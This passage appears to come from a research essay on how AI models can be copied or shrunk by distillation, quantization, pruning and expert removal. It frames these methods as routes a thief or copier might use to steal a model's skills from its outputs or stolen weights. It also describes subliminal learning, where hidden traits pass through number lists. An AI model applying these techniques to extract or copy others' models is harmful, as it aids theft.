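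Access to a network's internals lets a distiller copy it in harder cases. If a network has learned a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, copying the tree from the network's answers alone can be extremely slow. Boix-Adserà proves that a distiller who can see the neurons' activity can recover the tree quickly if each step of the reasoning corresponds to a weighted sum of that activity, even a sum over every neuron in the network. There is considerable evidence that trained networks represent many features this way, so spreading knowledge across neurons does not necessarily hide it from such a distiller.

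### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the costs for language models. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on web text, using the teachers' full probabilities, and looked for a formula that would predict a student's loss. Theirs was accurate to within about 1 per cent:

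student's loss = teacher's loss + *h* × (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

Here *N* is the number of weights in the student and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. The bracket shrinks as either grows, so a bigger student with more data gets closer to its teacher. The factor *h* depends on how good the teacher is compared with how good the student could get without it, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because *h* grows when the teacher is far ahead of the student, a better teacher can produce a worse student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found that stronger teachers did not always give better students, and that even a teacher weaker than its student could help.

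This formula also leaves out the teacher's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's number of weights and amount of training text affected the student only by changing the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss would therefore be equally easy to learn from, even if one were ten times larger. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that a big network is hard to distil because it is big, though the largest teacher they tested was tiny by 2026 standards.

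Their formula for the total compute adds the operations needed to train the student, run the teacher on the student's data and train the teacher. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per weight for every token, and running a model takes two. For example, a student with one billion weights might learn from 20 billion tokens, and a teacher with ten billion weights from 200 billion.

| Part of the cost | Operations |
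|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Running the teacher on the student's data | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10²² |

Busbridge and colleagues found that when the compute budget for a single student must also cover training and running the teacher, using the same total compute to train the student directly always gives a better model. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and when the student's compute budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training matches distillation, because a student with plenty of data no longer benefits from a teacher.

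A copier automatically meets the condition about the teacher, because somebody else has already trained the teacher. In the example, the copier pays for the first two parts, which come to about 4 per cent of what the owner spent on training the teacher. A customer of a commercial service would instead pay the company's price for the teacher's answers, and would get text rather than probabilities.

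### The same skill with different mistakes

A student can perform like its teacher without closely copying it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often student image networks agreed with their teachers. Agreement was over 99 per cent for a small network on simple pictures of digits. It was under 80 per cent on test images for a larger network, ResNet-56, trained on photographs in 100 categories, even though the student had the same design as the teacher and so could have copied it perfectly.

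Adding artificial images to the student's training data raised agreement but lowered accuracy. With less data, the student had been more accurate than the teacher, so it must have failed to copy some of the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was a more accurate combination of five networks, the best agreement was 86 per cent. Students of a different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as much, so a lot of the agreement came from both models being right.

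The main obstacle was gradient descent, which rarely finds a good copy of the teacher unless it starts close to one. In a test with a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79 per cent of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student part of the way between random weights and the teacher's final weights. A student that started a quarter of the way there still got stuck, but one that started three eighths of the way there reached almost 100 per cent agreement.

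Something similar seems to be true of language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how closely a student agreed with its teacher and how well it performed. Agreement may matter more when data is scarce. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that closer agreement was associated with larger gains on small datasets, though agreement never reached 100 per cent.

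Low agreement hinders attackers who need fidelity, but it hardly matters to a copier who wants only the skill. A more serious problem for that copier is that a student can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, by Wu, Lubana and colleagues, defines a mechanism as the set of features that a model's answer depends on. If a model still recognises a cow after someone changes the background from a field to a beach, its mechanism does not include the background.

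They tested this with pictures that offered three clues to the right answer: a photograph of an object, a picture of an item of clothing and the position of a box of scrambled pixels. They trained teachers and students on every combination of clues. When both teacher and student had the box, students learned to use its position and ignored the photograph. Students could also learn to use the clothing when their teacher had been trained without it, provided it matched the box in the students' training data.

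In another test, the teacher had learned a hard calculation on strings of ones and zeros. If an easy shortcut gave the same answer as the calculation in all of the student's training examples, the student learned only the shortcut. When the shortcut failed in some examples, the student learned the calculation, but more slowly the more often the shortcut worked. Wu and colleagues tried two other losses that tie the student more closely to the teacher. These often helped, but neither transferred the mechanisms perfectly, and the one that gave the closest match reduced accuracy by around 40 per cent in some tests.

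The copier's choice of prompts matters a great deal, because a student trained on easy or repetitive questions may match the teacher on a benchmark and then fail on real work. The copier can fix this by using more varied prompts, including some on which the shortcuts a student is likely to learn give wrong answers. This takes effort, but it doesn't require knowing the teacher's weights.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

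Students can also pick up things that nobody meant to teach them. Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then asked it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on these lists, which never mentioned cats, sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and wrote things like "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B.

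In these experiments, the teacher and the student started from the same weights. A version of the earlier four-weight network, with weights (2, 1, 2, 1), shows why that could matter. Its answer to the question (1, 0, 0, 0) is 2. Suppose the owner makes a teacher by raising the first weight to 3, which changes the answer to 3. This change represents the love of cats.

A student starts from the original weights and trains only on one unrelated question, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. The teacher answers 3.5 and the student 3, so gradient descent adds 0.25 to each of the student's weights. This also raises the student's answer to (1, 0, 0, 0) from 2 to 2.25, closer to the teacher's 3. A student that started from (1, 3, 3, 1) would answer 4 to the unrelated question, so training would subtract 0.25 from each of its weights. Its answer to (1, 0, 0, 0) would fall from 1 to 0.75, further from the teacher's.

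The trait passes to the student in this example because each weight contributes to many answers. Spreading knowledge across the weights can therefore make a model's outputs reveal more about it, at least to a student that started with the same weights.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much a shared starting point matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would transfer between models from two families, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. For example, a Qwen student chose tigers 8.4 per cent of the time before it trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, and 2.6 per cent afterwards. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between smaller models with different starting weights, training data and designs. The traits included preferences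 for trees and colours as well as animals.

The strength of the effect also varies with the trait and the task. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tested, but when the task was to summarise text, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a way to detect and block such traits without harming the student's performance. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites other work that found the effect easy to disrupt.

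A rival that trains its own model from scratch probably gets little from this effect. A fork of Goertzel's network might get more, because it would start from a snapshot of that network. If the fork's owners could still query the original, training the fork on its answers might help it catch up on more than the subjects they asked about. Nobody appears to have tested whether difficult skills can pass between models the way a preference for cats can.

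### One neuron or a thousand

Hinton and his co-authors thought people had been slow to explore distillation because they equated a network's knowledge with its weights. That makes it hard to see how a network with different weights could have the same knowledge. Hinton and his co-authors suggested thinking of the knowledge instead as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which any suitable network could learn.

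On that view, how a teacher stores its knowledge should make no difference to a copier who sees only its answers. The single-neuron network used earlier to explain weight extraction is an exact example. If its one neuron were replaced with 1,000 identical neurons, each with an outgoing weight of 0.003 instead of 3, the knowledge would be spread over all of them, and a thief who took one would get a thousandth of the effect. But the new network would give the same answer as the old one to every question, so a copier who asked both networks the same questions would collect the same training data and end up with the same student.

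The same goes for a model split between machines, and for a group of cooperating agents if customers see the same answers a single model would give. Spreading knowledge out can protect it from distillation only by changing the answers or limiting who sees them. Goertzel's controller might benefit from such a limit, since outsiders would see the network's conclusions but not the individual decisions that led to them.

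Real networks do not grow by duplicating neurons. Developers build larger networks because they can learn more, and a student has more to learn from a more capable teacher. Someone copying the teacher may therefore need many more prompts, or a student so large that it is expensive.

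## How small a useful copy can be

How large a student model has to be depends on what it needs to store. Each weight takes up a fixed number of bits, so a model with few weights can hold only a limited amount of information, however well its developer trains it. This limit matters much more for facts than for skills such as algebra, because a model has to store each fact separately but can use one method to solve many problems.

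### Two bits per weight

To measure how many facts fit in a model, researchers need facts that contain a known amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. There were 200 possible birth cities, so recording the right one takes log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6. Recording all of a person's details takes about 47 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li described these people in varied English sentences, trained models of many sizes on the descriptions and used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored.

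The models stored about 2 bits per weight across a wide range of sizes and designs. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could store the facts about roughly 40 million of these people, but only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead of sentences and measured how much a trained model helped to compress them. With 1,024 equally likely tokens, writing one down takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, one bit is enough to identify it, so the model must have stored the other 9. They added up these savings over a dataset and kept enlarging it until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

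Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from what each experiment counted. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn English and recognise the same fact in different wordings. The random strings had no grammar to learn, and every token a model predicted better than chance added to its total.

At 2 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights can hold 250 gigabytes, and one with eight billion weights can hold 2 gigabytes, or 0.8 per cent as much. At 3.6 bits per weight, the capacities are 450 and 3.6 gigabytes, and the ratio is the same. No training method could fit 250 gigabytes of unrelated facts into the smaller model.

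### Facts a small model can do without

This limit applies to information that a model cannot work out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. A model might narrow it down to a range of about 500 years, but identifying the right year still takes about 9 bits. By contrast, a model that can do arithmetic can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored the answer.

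A large model's memory may also be partly empty, or full of things a copier doesn't want. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with seven billion weights can store 14 billion bits, which is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They also found that adding seven junk tokens for every useful one cut the useful knowledge a model stored to a twentieth, when each useful fact appeared 100 times in training. With the useful text labelled, models stored half as much as they did without the junk. So a copier who wanted only one subject and chose the training text carefully might fit most of it into a student with eight billion weights.

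General-purpose models of that size know far less than the biggest ones. Li tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest were about computer scientists whose work had only 10 to 50 citations. Among open-weight models, the share of questions answered rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. On that trend, a model with a trillion weights answers about 72 per cent of the questions and one with eight billion about 39 per cent. The smaller model has only 0.8 per cent as many weights but answers more than half as many questions, because models of every size tend to learn well-known facts first.

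Small models are not catching up on this test. Between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given model size rose by 0.13 points a month, which could easily be chance. If knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning, the rise would have been about 1.3 points a month.

Better recall might close some of the gap. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, found that leading models had stored nearly all the facts they were asked about but failed to recall many of them. But extra reasoning helps only modestly. Li compared 30 models with and without a mode that makes them reason before answering. The mode improved 18 of them, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points.

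A copier can also let the student look things up. A 250-gigabyte database fits on an ordinary laptop, and the copier could fill it with reference books, scientific papers and the teacher's own saved answers. Li cites earlier research in which searching turned up less popular facts that a model could not recall.

For this to work well, the student has to search when it doesn't know something instead of making up an answer. Some very small models are already good at declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures both what models know and how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, which has fewer than two billion weights, gives wrong answers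 to only 8 per cent of the questions it fails to get right, and it could run a search for most of the others.

Looking things up cannot replace all stored knowledge, because the fact must be written down somewhere and the student model must identify it as useful. A model that has never encountered a theorem, for example, will not search for it.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The clearest evidence on how well skills fit into small models comes from R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion weights and writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek collected 800,000 examples of R1's output and trained six existing Qwen and Llama models on them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

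The table compares these students' percentage scores with their teacher's on the 2024 AIME, difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Size relative to R1 | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 0.2% | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1% | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1.2% | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
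| Qwen, 14 billion | 2.1% | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 4.8% | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 10% | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, 671 billion | 100% | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student is less than 5 per cent of R1's size but achieved 91 per cent of R1's mathematics score. The smallest student was much weaker, particularly in science, where guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. But it still beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in mathematics by 28.9 to 9.3.

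DeepSeek also used more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without a teacher model, to train the 32-billion-weight Qwen model to reason. That version scored 47 per cent in mathematics and 40.2 in programming, well below the distilled student. In earlier trials with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve scores on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. It worked better on a 7-billion-weight model that specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3 per cent, compared with 55.5 for R1's student of the same size.

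So a model can be too small to discover a way of reasoning but big enough to use it once a larger model has written it out. This weakens one of Goertzel's reasons for thinking his network would be hard to copy. Even if a planet-sized network took years to learn his inference controller, a small model might be able to imitate it if outsiders could see enough of the controller's decisions.

R1's students got only part of their ability from R1, since they had already learned language and a good deal of mathematics in their original training. That earlier training makes a large difference. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 63 per cent on the 2025 AIME, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size, scored zero. Qwen3-4B, half the size, scored 60 per cent.

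Sometimes a model needs only a very small change to do well at a task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion weights to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The original weights must already have contained nearly everything the model needed. Such a small change was enough only with reinforcement learning. Training on written solutions, as in distillation, took changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score, though these were still tiny compared with the whole model. A copier who starts from a good open-weight model may therefore need to take much less from the teacher than comparing the two models' final scores would suggest.

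### Lessons that are too hard

A strong teacher's reasoning can be too difficult for a small student to learn from. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between a teacher that wrote long, exploratory working and one that wrote short working. Another was between a teacher with 72 billion weights and one with three billion. The table gives five of the students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

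| Student's weights | Long working | Short working | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with up to three billion weights learned more from short worked solutions, and the two smallest learned more from the weaker teacher. The larger students did better with long solutions and the stronger teacher. The researchers suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a long solution. In support, they found that a 1.5-billion-weight model specialising in mathematics had much less trouble with long solutions than a general model of the same size.

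The three-billion-parameter student model scored 45.9 when a fifth of its training solutions had long reasoning and the rest had short reasoning. It scored lower when trained on either kind alone.

More recent results suggest that the problem was mostly in the training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe a model with three billion weights from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. They started with a Qwen model for programming and had stronger models write several solutions to each problem, to show the student different approaches. The student trained first on all of this material, then on harder problems that had solutions of at least 5,000 tokens and that its 1.5-billion-weight predecessor had got wrong at least three times out of four. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and trained the model on its own best solutions.

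VibeThinker-3B is less than half a per cent of the size of DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion, but it nearly matched them on 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 76.4 per cent, against 78.3 for DeepSeek and 81.8 for Kimi. It also scored 94.3 per cent on the 2026 AIME. Its programs passed 96.1 per cent of the time in online programming contests held in April and May 2026, too recently for the problems to have been in its training data.

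It still lagged behind larger models on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning with checkable answers can fit into a compact core, while broad knowledge needs many weights to cover facts and unusual cases. Li's results on factual recall fit this well. Mathematics and programming contests may be unusually favourable to small models, though. Their problems contain most of the information needed to solve them, and a computer can check millions of practice answers, whereas much professional work has neither advantage.

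### Rounding the weights

Someone who has the teacher's weights, either because they stole them or because the owner published them, can shrink the model directly. The simplest way is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and four bits only 16, so a weight of 0.3172 might become 0.3. A trillion-weight model fills 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half a terabyte at four.

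Models tolerate quantization well. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends settings with eight-bit and four-bit weights as essentially lossless, although accuracy falls more on harder problems. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that four-bit weights lowered Qwen3-30B's scores by less than four points on most reasoning tests, but caused a large drop in Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME.

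Rounding a model to three bits can make it both less accurate and slower. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that one three-bit method cut a model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 85.6 to 47 per cent and increased its output from 5,200 to about 23,400 tokens per problem. A different three-bit method kept the score at 71.6 per cent. Size again helped, as a 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 per cent of its accuracy on average with the most damaging method.

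The storage experiments offer a partial explanation. Using random strings, Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised a model's capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of models that were already full of facts. The models still held 2 bits of knowledge per weight when rounded to eight bits, but only 0.7 when rounded to four. A thief can therefore halve the size of a typical 16-bit file with almost no loss of knowledge, and can often quarter it, but cannot halve it many more times.

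### Removing neurons and experts

Pruning removes weights, and it usually does more damage than quantization. *UniComp* (2026) compared several ways of shrinking Llama-3.1-8B. After one kind of pruning, the model kept 84 per cent of its original score on multiple-choice tests of knowledge but only 40 per cent of its reasoning score. A method that removes whole layers and then retrains the rest by distillation kept 92 per cent of the knowledge score and 47 per cent of the reasoning score. Quantization kept over 97 per cent of the knowledge score.

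This seems to contradict the idea that skills need less room than facts. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found the opposite pattern in shrunken versions of R1, where the number of weights affected knowledge more than reasoning. Damaging a trained model is also different from training a small one. If pruning makes a model go wrong at one step in 20, it will still answer 95 per cent of one-step questions correctly, but it will complete only 36 per cent of 20-step solutions. Multiple-choice tests are easier to pass too, because the model only has to recognise the right fact.

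Retraining can repair this damage, but sometimes only for the task used in the retraining, which may be enough for a thief who needs only one skill. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that pruned models retrained on school word problems solved those reasonably well but often answered science and common-sense questions with nonsense.

A mixture-of-experts model offers larger pieces to remove. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, ran such models on sample text and measured how strongly each expert contributed to the output for the tokens that used it. They then deleted the weakest quarter or half of the experts, with no retraining. These are the results for the two largest models they tried, in per cent:

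| Model | Experts kept | Writing code | Fixing bugs in real software | Multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | All | 63.6 | 54.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Half | 61.9 | 52.2 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2, a trillion weights | All | 63.1 | 55.4 | 78.0 |
| Kimi-K2, a trillion weights | Half | 62.4 | 57.6 | 64.3 |

Both models programmed almost as well after losing half their experts, but other abilities declined more. Kimi-K2 lost nearly 14 points on the multiple-choice tests, and its score for using software tools over a long conversation fell from 35.5 to 16.4. One would expect the multiple-choice loss if facts are spread across all the experts. Li's tests also suggest this, since a mixture-of-experts model's total number of weights predicted its knowledge better than the number it uses for each token.

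For programming, these results are strong evidence against super-additivity, the premise that no part of a network can do what the whole can, because half of each model was nearly as good as all of it. But performance depends on which experts are kept. When Lasby and colleagues removed the experts that Qwen3-Coder used least often, its coding score fell to 1 per cent. When they chose the experts by running models on general web text instead of code, several of the shrunken models could no longer write a working program. A thief who captured half the machines running such a model would get only the experts on those machines, and might have to do a lot of retraining. Someone with the complete file could keep the best experts for the job, though half of Kimi-K2 is still about 500 billion weights.

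### Trying to cut out a single skill

Extracting one skill without the rest would be far more useful to a thief. Michaud and colleagues studied how to do this because they thought small specialised models might be cheaper and safer than general ones.

The first experiments used an artificial task. The network receives a string of ones and zeros and must determine whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. For example, if the four relevant positions contain 1, 0, 1 and 1, the answer is odd. The researchers set four easy problems, each about a different group of four positions, and a hard one about all 16 positions together. A network that can solve the easy problems can solve the hard one by combining the four answers.

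When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five problems, 27 learned the hard one. They trained another 40 on the hard problem alone, and none learned it, even after two billion examples. A copier who wants one advanced skill may therefore have to teach the student simpler skills first, which would make the student less narrow and perhaps larger. Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is contrived, and point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from general text.

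Next, they trained networks on two separate families of these problems and tried to keep the ability to solve one while deleting the ability to solve the other. They removed neurons one at a time, starting with those that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. Performance on that family soon fell, but a short period of retraining restored it. The same was often true of the family they were trying to delete. Even after they removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the first ability, retraining could restore part of the second. How much came back depended heavily on the network's random starting weights.

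The researchers solved this problem by training the network on the skill they wanted while applying a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. This gathered the skill into fewer neurons. The researchers could then prune much further, and retraining no longer brought back the other skill. So the skills had been spread out because the original training did nothing to keep them apart.

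A thief has little reason to mind copying some unwanted skills along with the one they want. Skills that are hard to separate are more of a problem for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model before publishing it.

The researchers then compared pruning with distillation on a more natural task, recognising the even digits in a standard set of handwritten numbers. The original network had 2,400 hidden neurons and was 98.7 per cent accurate on all ten digits. They wanted a smaller network that was 97 per cent accurate on the even ones. Pruning followed by retraining needed less data than distillation for a network of the same size. Unlike distillation or training from scratch, it could also reliably reach the target with fewer than 25 neurons, about 1 per cent of the original number.

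They found much the same with language models that predict Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B to various sizes and retrained what was left on Python files. For comparison, they distilled Llama-3.1-8B into models that started from random weights. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models predicted code substantially better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to distillation, because copiers usually distil into a model that is already trained, as DeepSeek did with R1. The researchers also call the result tentative, since they did not tune the training settings for each size. They did not check what the pruned models could still do apart from Python.

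Their most revealing result was that, after a moderate amount of retraining, models with neurons removed at random did about as well as models that had lost the neurons that seemed least important for Python. If there had been a distinct group of Python neurons, removing neurons from that group should have done more harm than removing others.

This supports both sides of the argument about distributed knowledge. The Python skill has no single location, so a thief cannot find it and cut it out. The thief doesn't need to, though, because almost any large enough set of neurons contains enough of the skill to give retraining a head start. Hinton's small network recovered from damage in a similar way in 1986. Choosing the right experts mattered far more in Lasby and colleagues' tests, probably because they did no retraining.

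The random pruning left some neurons in every layer, but a thief who captured a few machines from a network like Pluralis's would get some whole layers and nothing from the others. A model with missing layers might be much harder to repair, and Michaud and colleagues did not test that case.

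## Distilling many models or agents into one

A group of models can sometimes do things that none of its members can do alone. If a developer can train one model to do those things, a thief could steal the group's advantage by copying a single file. This makes distilling a group the most direct test of super-additivity, Goertzel's first premise. Researchers have run versions of this test for about 25 years, because distillation began as a way to replace many models with one.

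### Ten networks into one

The simplest group is an ensemble, which combines several models' answers to the same question by voting or averaging their probabilities. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, but ten networks take ten times as much memory and computation as one.

In 2000, Zeng and Martinez described an early way around this in *Using A Neural Network to Approximate An Ensemble of Classifiers*. They trained ten small networks on different random samples of the same data. Then they generated 500 new examples with similar statistics, recorded how the ten networks voted on each, and trained a single student network to predict the shares of the vote. Across 16 datasets, the student was almost as accurate as the ensemble and used 81 per cent less memory. A student trained only on which answer got the most votes kept a little over half of the ensemble's advantage.

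In 2006, Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed much larger ensembles, which could contain many kinds of model. The student models had as little as a thousandth of the ensemble's weights and were often just as accurate. Hinton and colleagues credit this work as the forerunner of their own method.

They tried that method on a speech recogniser similar to the one in Android phones. They trained an ensemble of ten networks, each with 85 million weights, on the same 2,000 hours of English speech, starting each network from different random weights. The networks learned to identify the sound in each short slice of a recording. A student the size of one of these networks kept 86 per cent of the ensemble's gain in accuracy over a single network. It also got the same share of words wrong as the ensemble, which is the measure that matters to users.

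The share is sometimes lower. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) reports similar tests on photographs in 100 categories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in all three sets of experiments.

| Task | One model | Ten models | Student | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 small datasets | 77.1 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 94% |
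| Speech sounds | 58.9 | 61.1 | 60.8 | 86% |
| Photographs, narrow network | 71.66 | 76.85 | 73.74 | 40% |
| Photographs, wide network | 80.03 | 83.18 | 82.67 | 84% |

The wide network may have kept more of the gain because it has far more neurons in each layer. But the ensemble's advantage came from training its members separately, not from its size. When Allen-Zhu and Li joined ten of the narrow networks and trained them as one, the combined network scored 68.88 per cent, worse than a single narrow network. After separate training, a single network the size of one member could learn much of what the ensemble had learned.

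### Wheels, headlights and whiskers

Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that a picture usually contains several clues to what it shows, and that different networks learn different clues. Suppose a network has to tell cars from cats. Cars have wheels and headlights, and cats have whiskers and bright eyes. Both clues for the class are visible in 80 per cent of pictures, and only one is visible in the rest. Each picture also has a faint trace of a clue from the other class, such as headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes.

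The network quickly learns one clue for each class, say wheels and whiskers. These are enough to classify 90 per cent of the training pictures, including all those that show both clues for their class and half of those that show only one. Pictures that the network already gets right have almost no further effect on its weights, so it learns little about headlights. It memorises the remaining 10 per cent of pictures by their incidental details. It then gets every training picture right, but only about 90 per cent of new ones.

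A second network with different starting weights may learn headlights instead. If each clue is equally likely, the chance that ten networks all learn the same clue for cars is one in 512. The ensemble will therefore almost certainly use both clues.

Given a picture of a car whose headlights look like eyes, the ensemble gives "car" a score of 2, one for each clue, and "cat" a score of 0.1. A student that detects only wheels and whiskers can label the picture correctly, but it must also learn to detect eyes to reproduce the 0.1.

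The proof assumes two-layer networks that all have the same design and training data. The data must have many classes, each with two unrelated clues, and no labeling mistakes. Under these conditions, the ensemble and its student each make at most about a fiftieth as many errors as a single network. A student of a single network makes about half as many errors as its teacher, because it learns its teacher's clues as well as some of its own.

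The student must also be able to learn every clue. Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning*, an account of the same research for a wider audience, describes a test using models that each had a fixed, random set of clues, so that training could change only how much each clue counted. On photographs in ten categories, one model scored 66.68 per cent and an ensemble of ten scored 70.54. The student scored 66.01, keeping none of the ensemble's advantage, because it could not use clues that only the other models had.

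This failure comes closer to supporting Goertzel's argument than the successful experiments do. A group's advantage resists distillation when it depends on something the student cannot acquire through any training.

### Teams that talk

Language-model agents working as a team can read each other's reasoning, point out mistakes and change their own answers, whereas the members of an ensemble never communicate. A team therefore seems more likely than an ensemble to have abilities that its members lack.

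Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDi*, trained a version of Mistral-7B, a small model with about seven billion weights, on discussions between GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. The three models each answered a problem and then discussed it for up to three rounds, stopping when they agreed. The student learned from 1,000 discussions for each of five tests of common sense and mathematics. It was trained on wrong answers as well as right ones, and on a record of which messages each agent had read before replying. For comparison, the researchers trained other students on GPT-4's solutions alone, and on the solutions all three models gave before the discussion.

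| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| The team | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 alone | 74.6 |
| Student of the team's full discussions | 56.9 |
| Student of the three models before discussion | 53.8 |
| Student of GPT-4 | 52.3 |
| Student before training | 46.2 |

The team beat GPT-4 by 4.5 points, and the student distilled from the team beat the one distilled from GPT-4 by 4.6. By that measure, distillation preserved the whole benefit of teamwork. About a third of the 4.6 points came from having three teachers instead of one, and the rest came from the records of their discussions.

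The student was a poor copy by a stricter measure, scoring 22 points below the team and 18 below GPT-4 alone. Most of that gap probably reflects how weak the student was to begin with, since GPT-4's student had similar trouble. The student also took far less compute to run, because it was a much smaller model and wrote 4.5 times fewer tokens per problem than the team.

More recently, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, had five copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, debate problems for up to three rounds. They kept reasoning that led to the right answer, and particularly wanted cases where an agent corrected a mistake after criticism.

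They compared several ways of using these records. In one, the student imitated a varied selection of the debaters' solutions. In another, a separate model learned to grade each reasoning step, and reinforcement learning rewarded the student for steps with good grades. They also trained students on the correct answers without any reasoning. The table gives scores on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, for students trained on its 7,473 practice questions.

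| Student | Before training | Answers only | Debaters' solutions | Graded steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 48.7 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 89.1 |

Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.8 per cent across all their tests, and describe the result as only slightly worse than a debating team's. Training a student with eight billion weights took between six hours on one high-end chip and 20 hours on eight, not counting the debates. The trained student then replaced five agents debating for up to three rounds.

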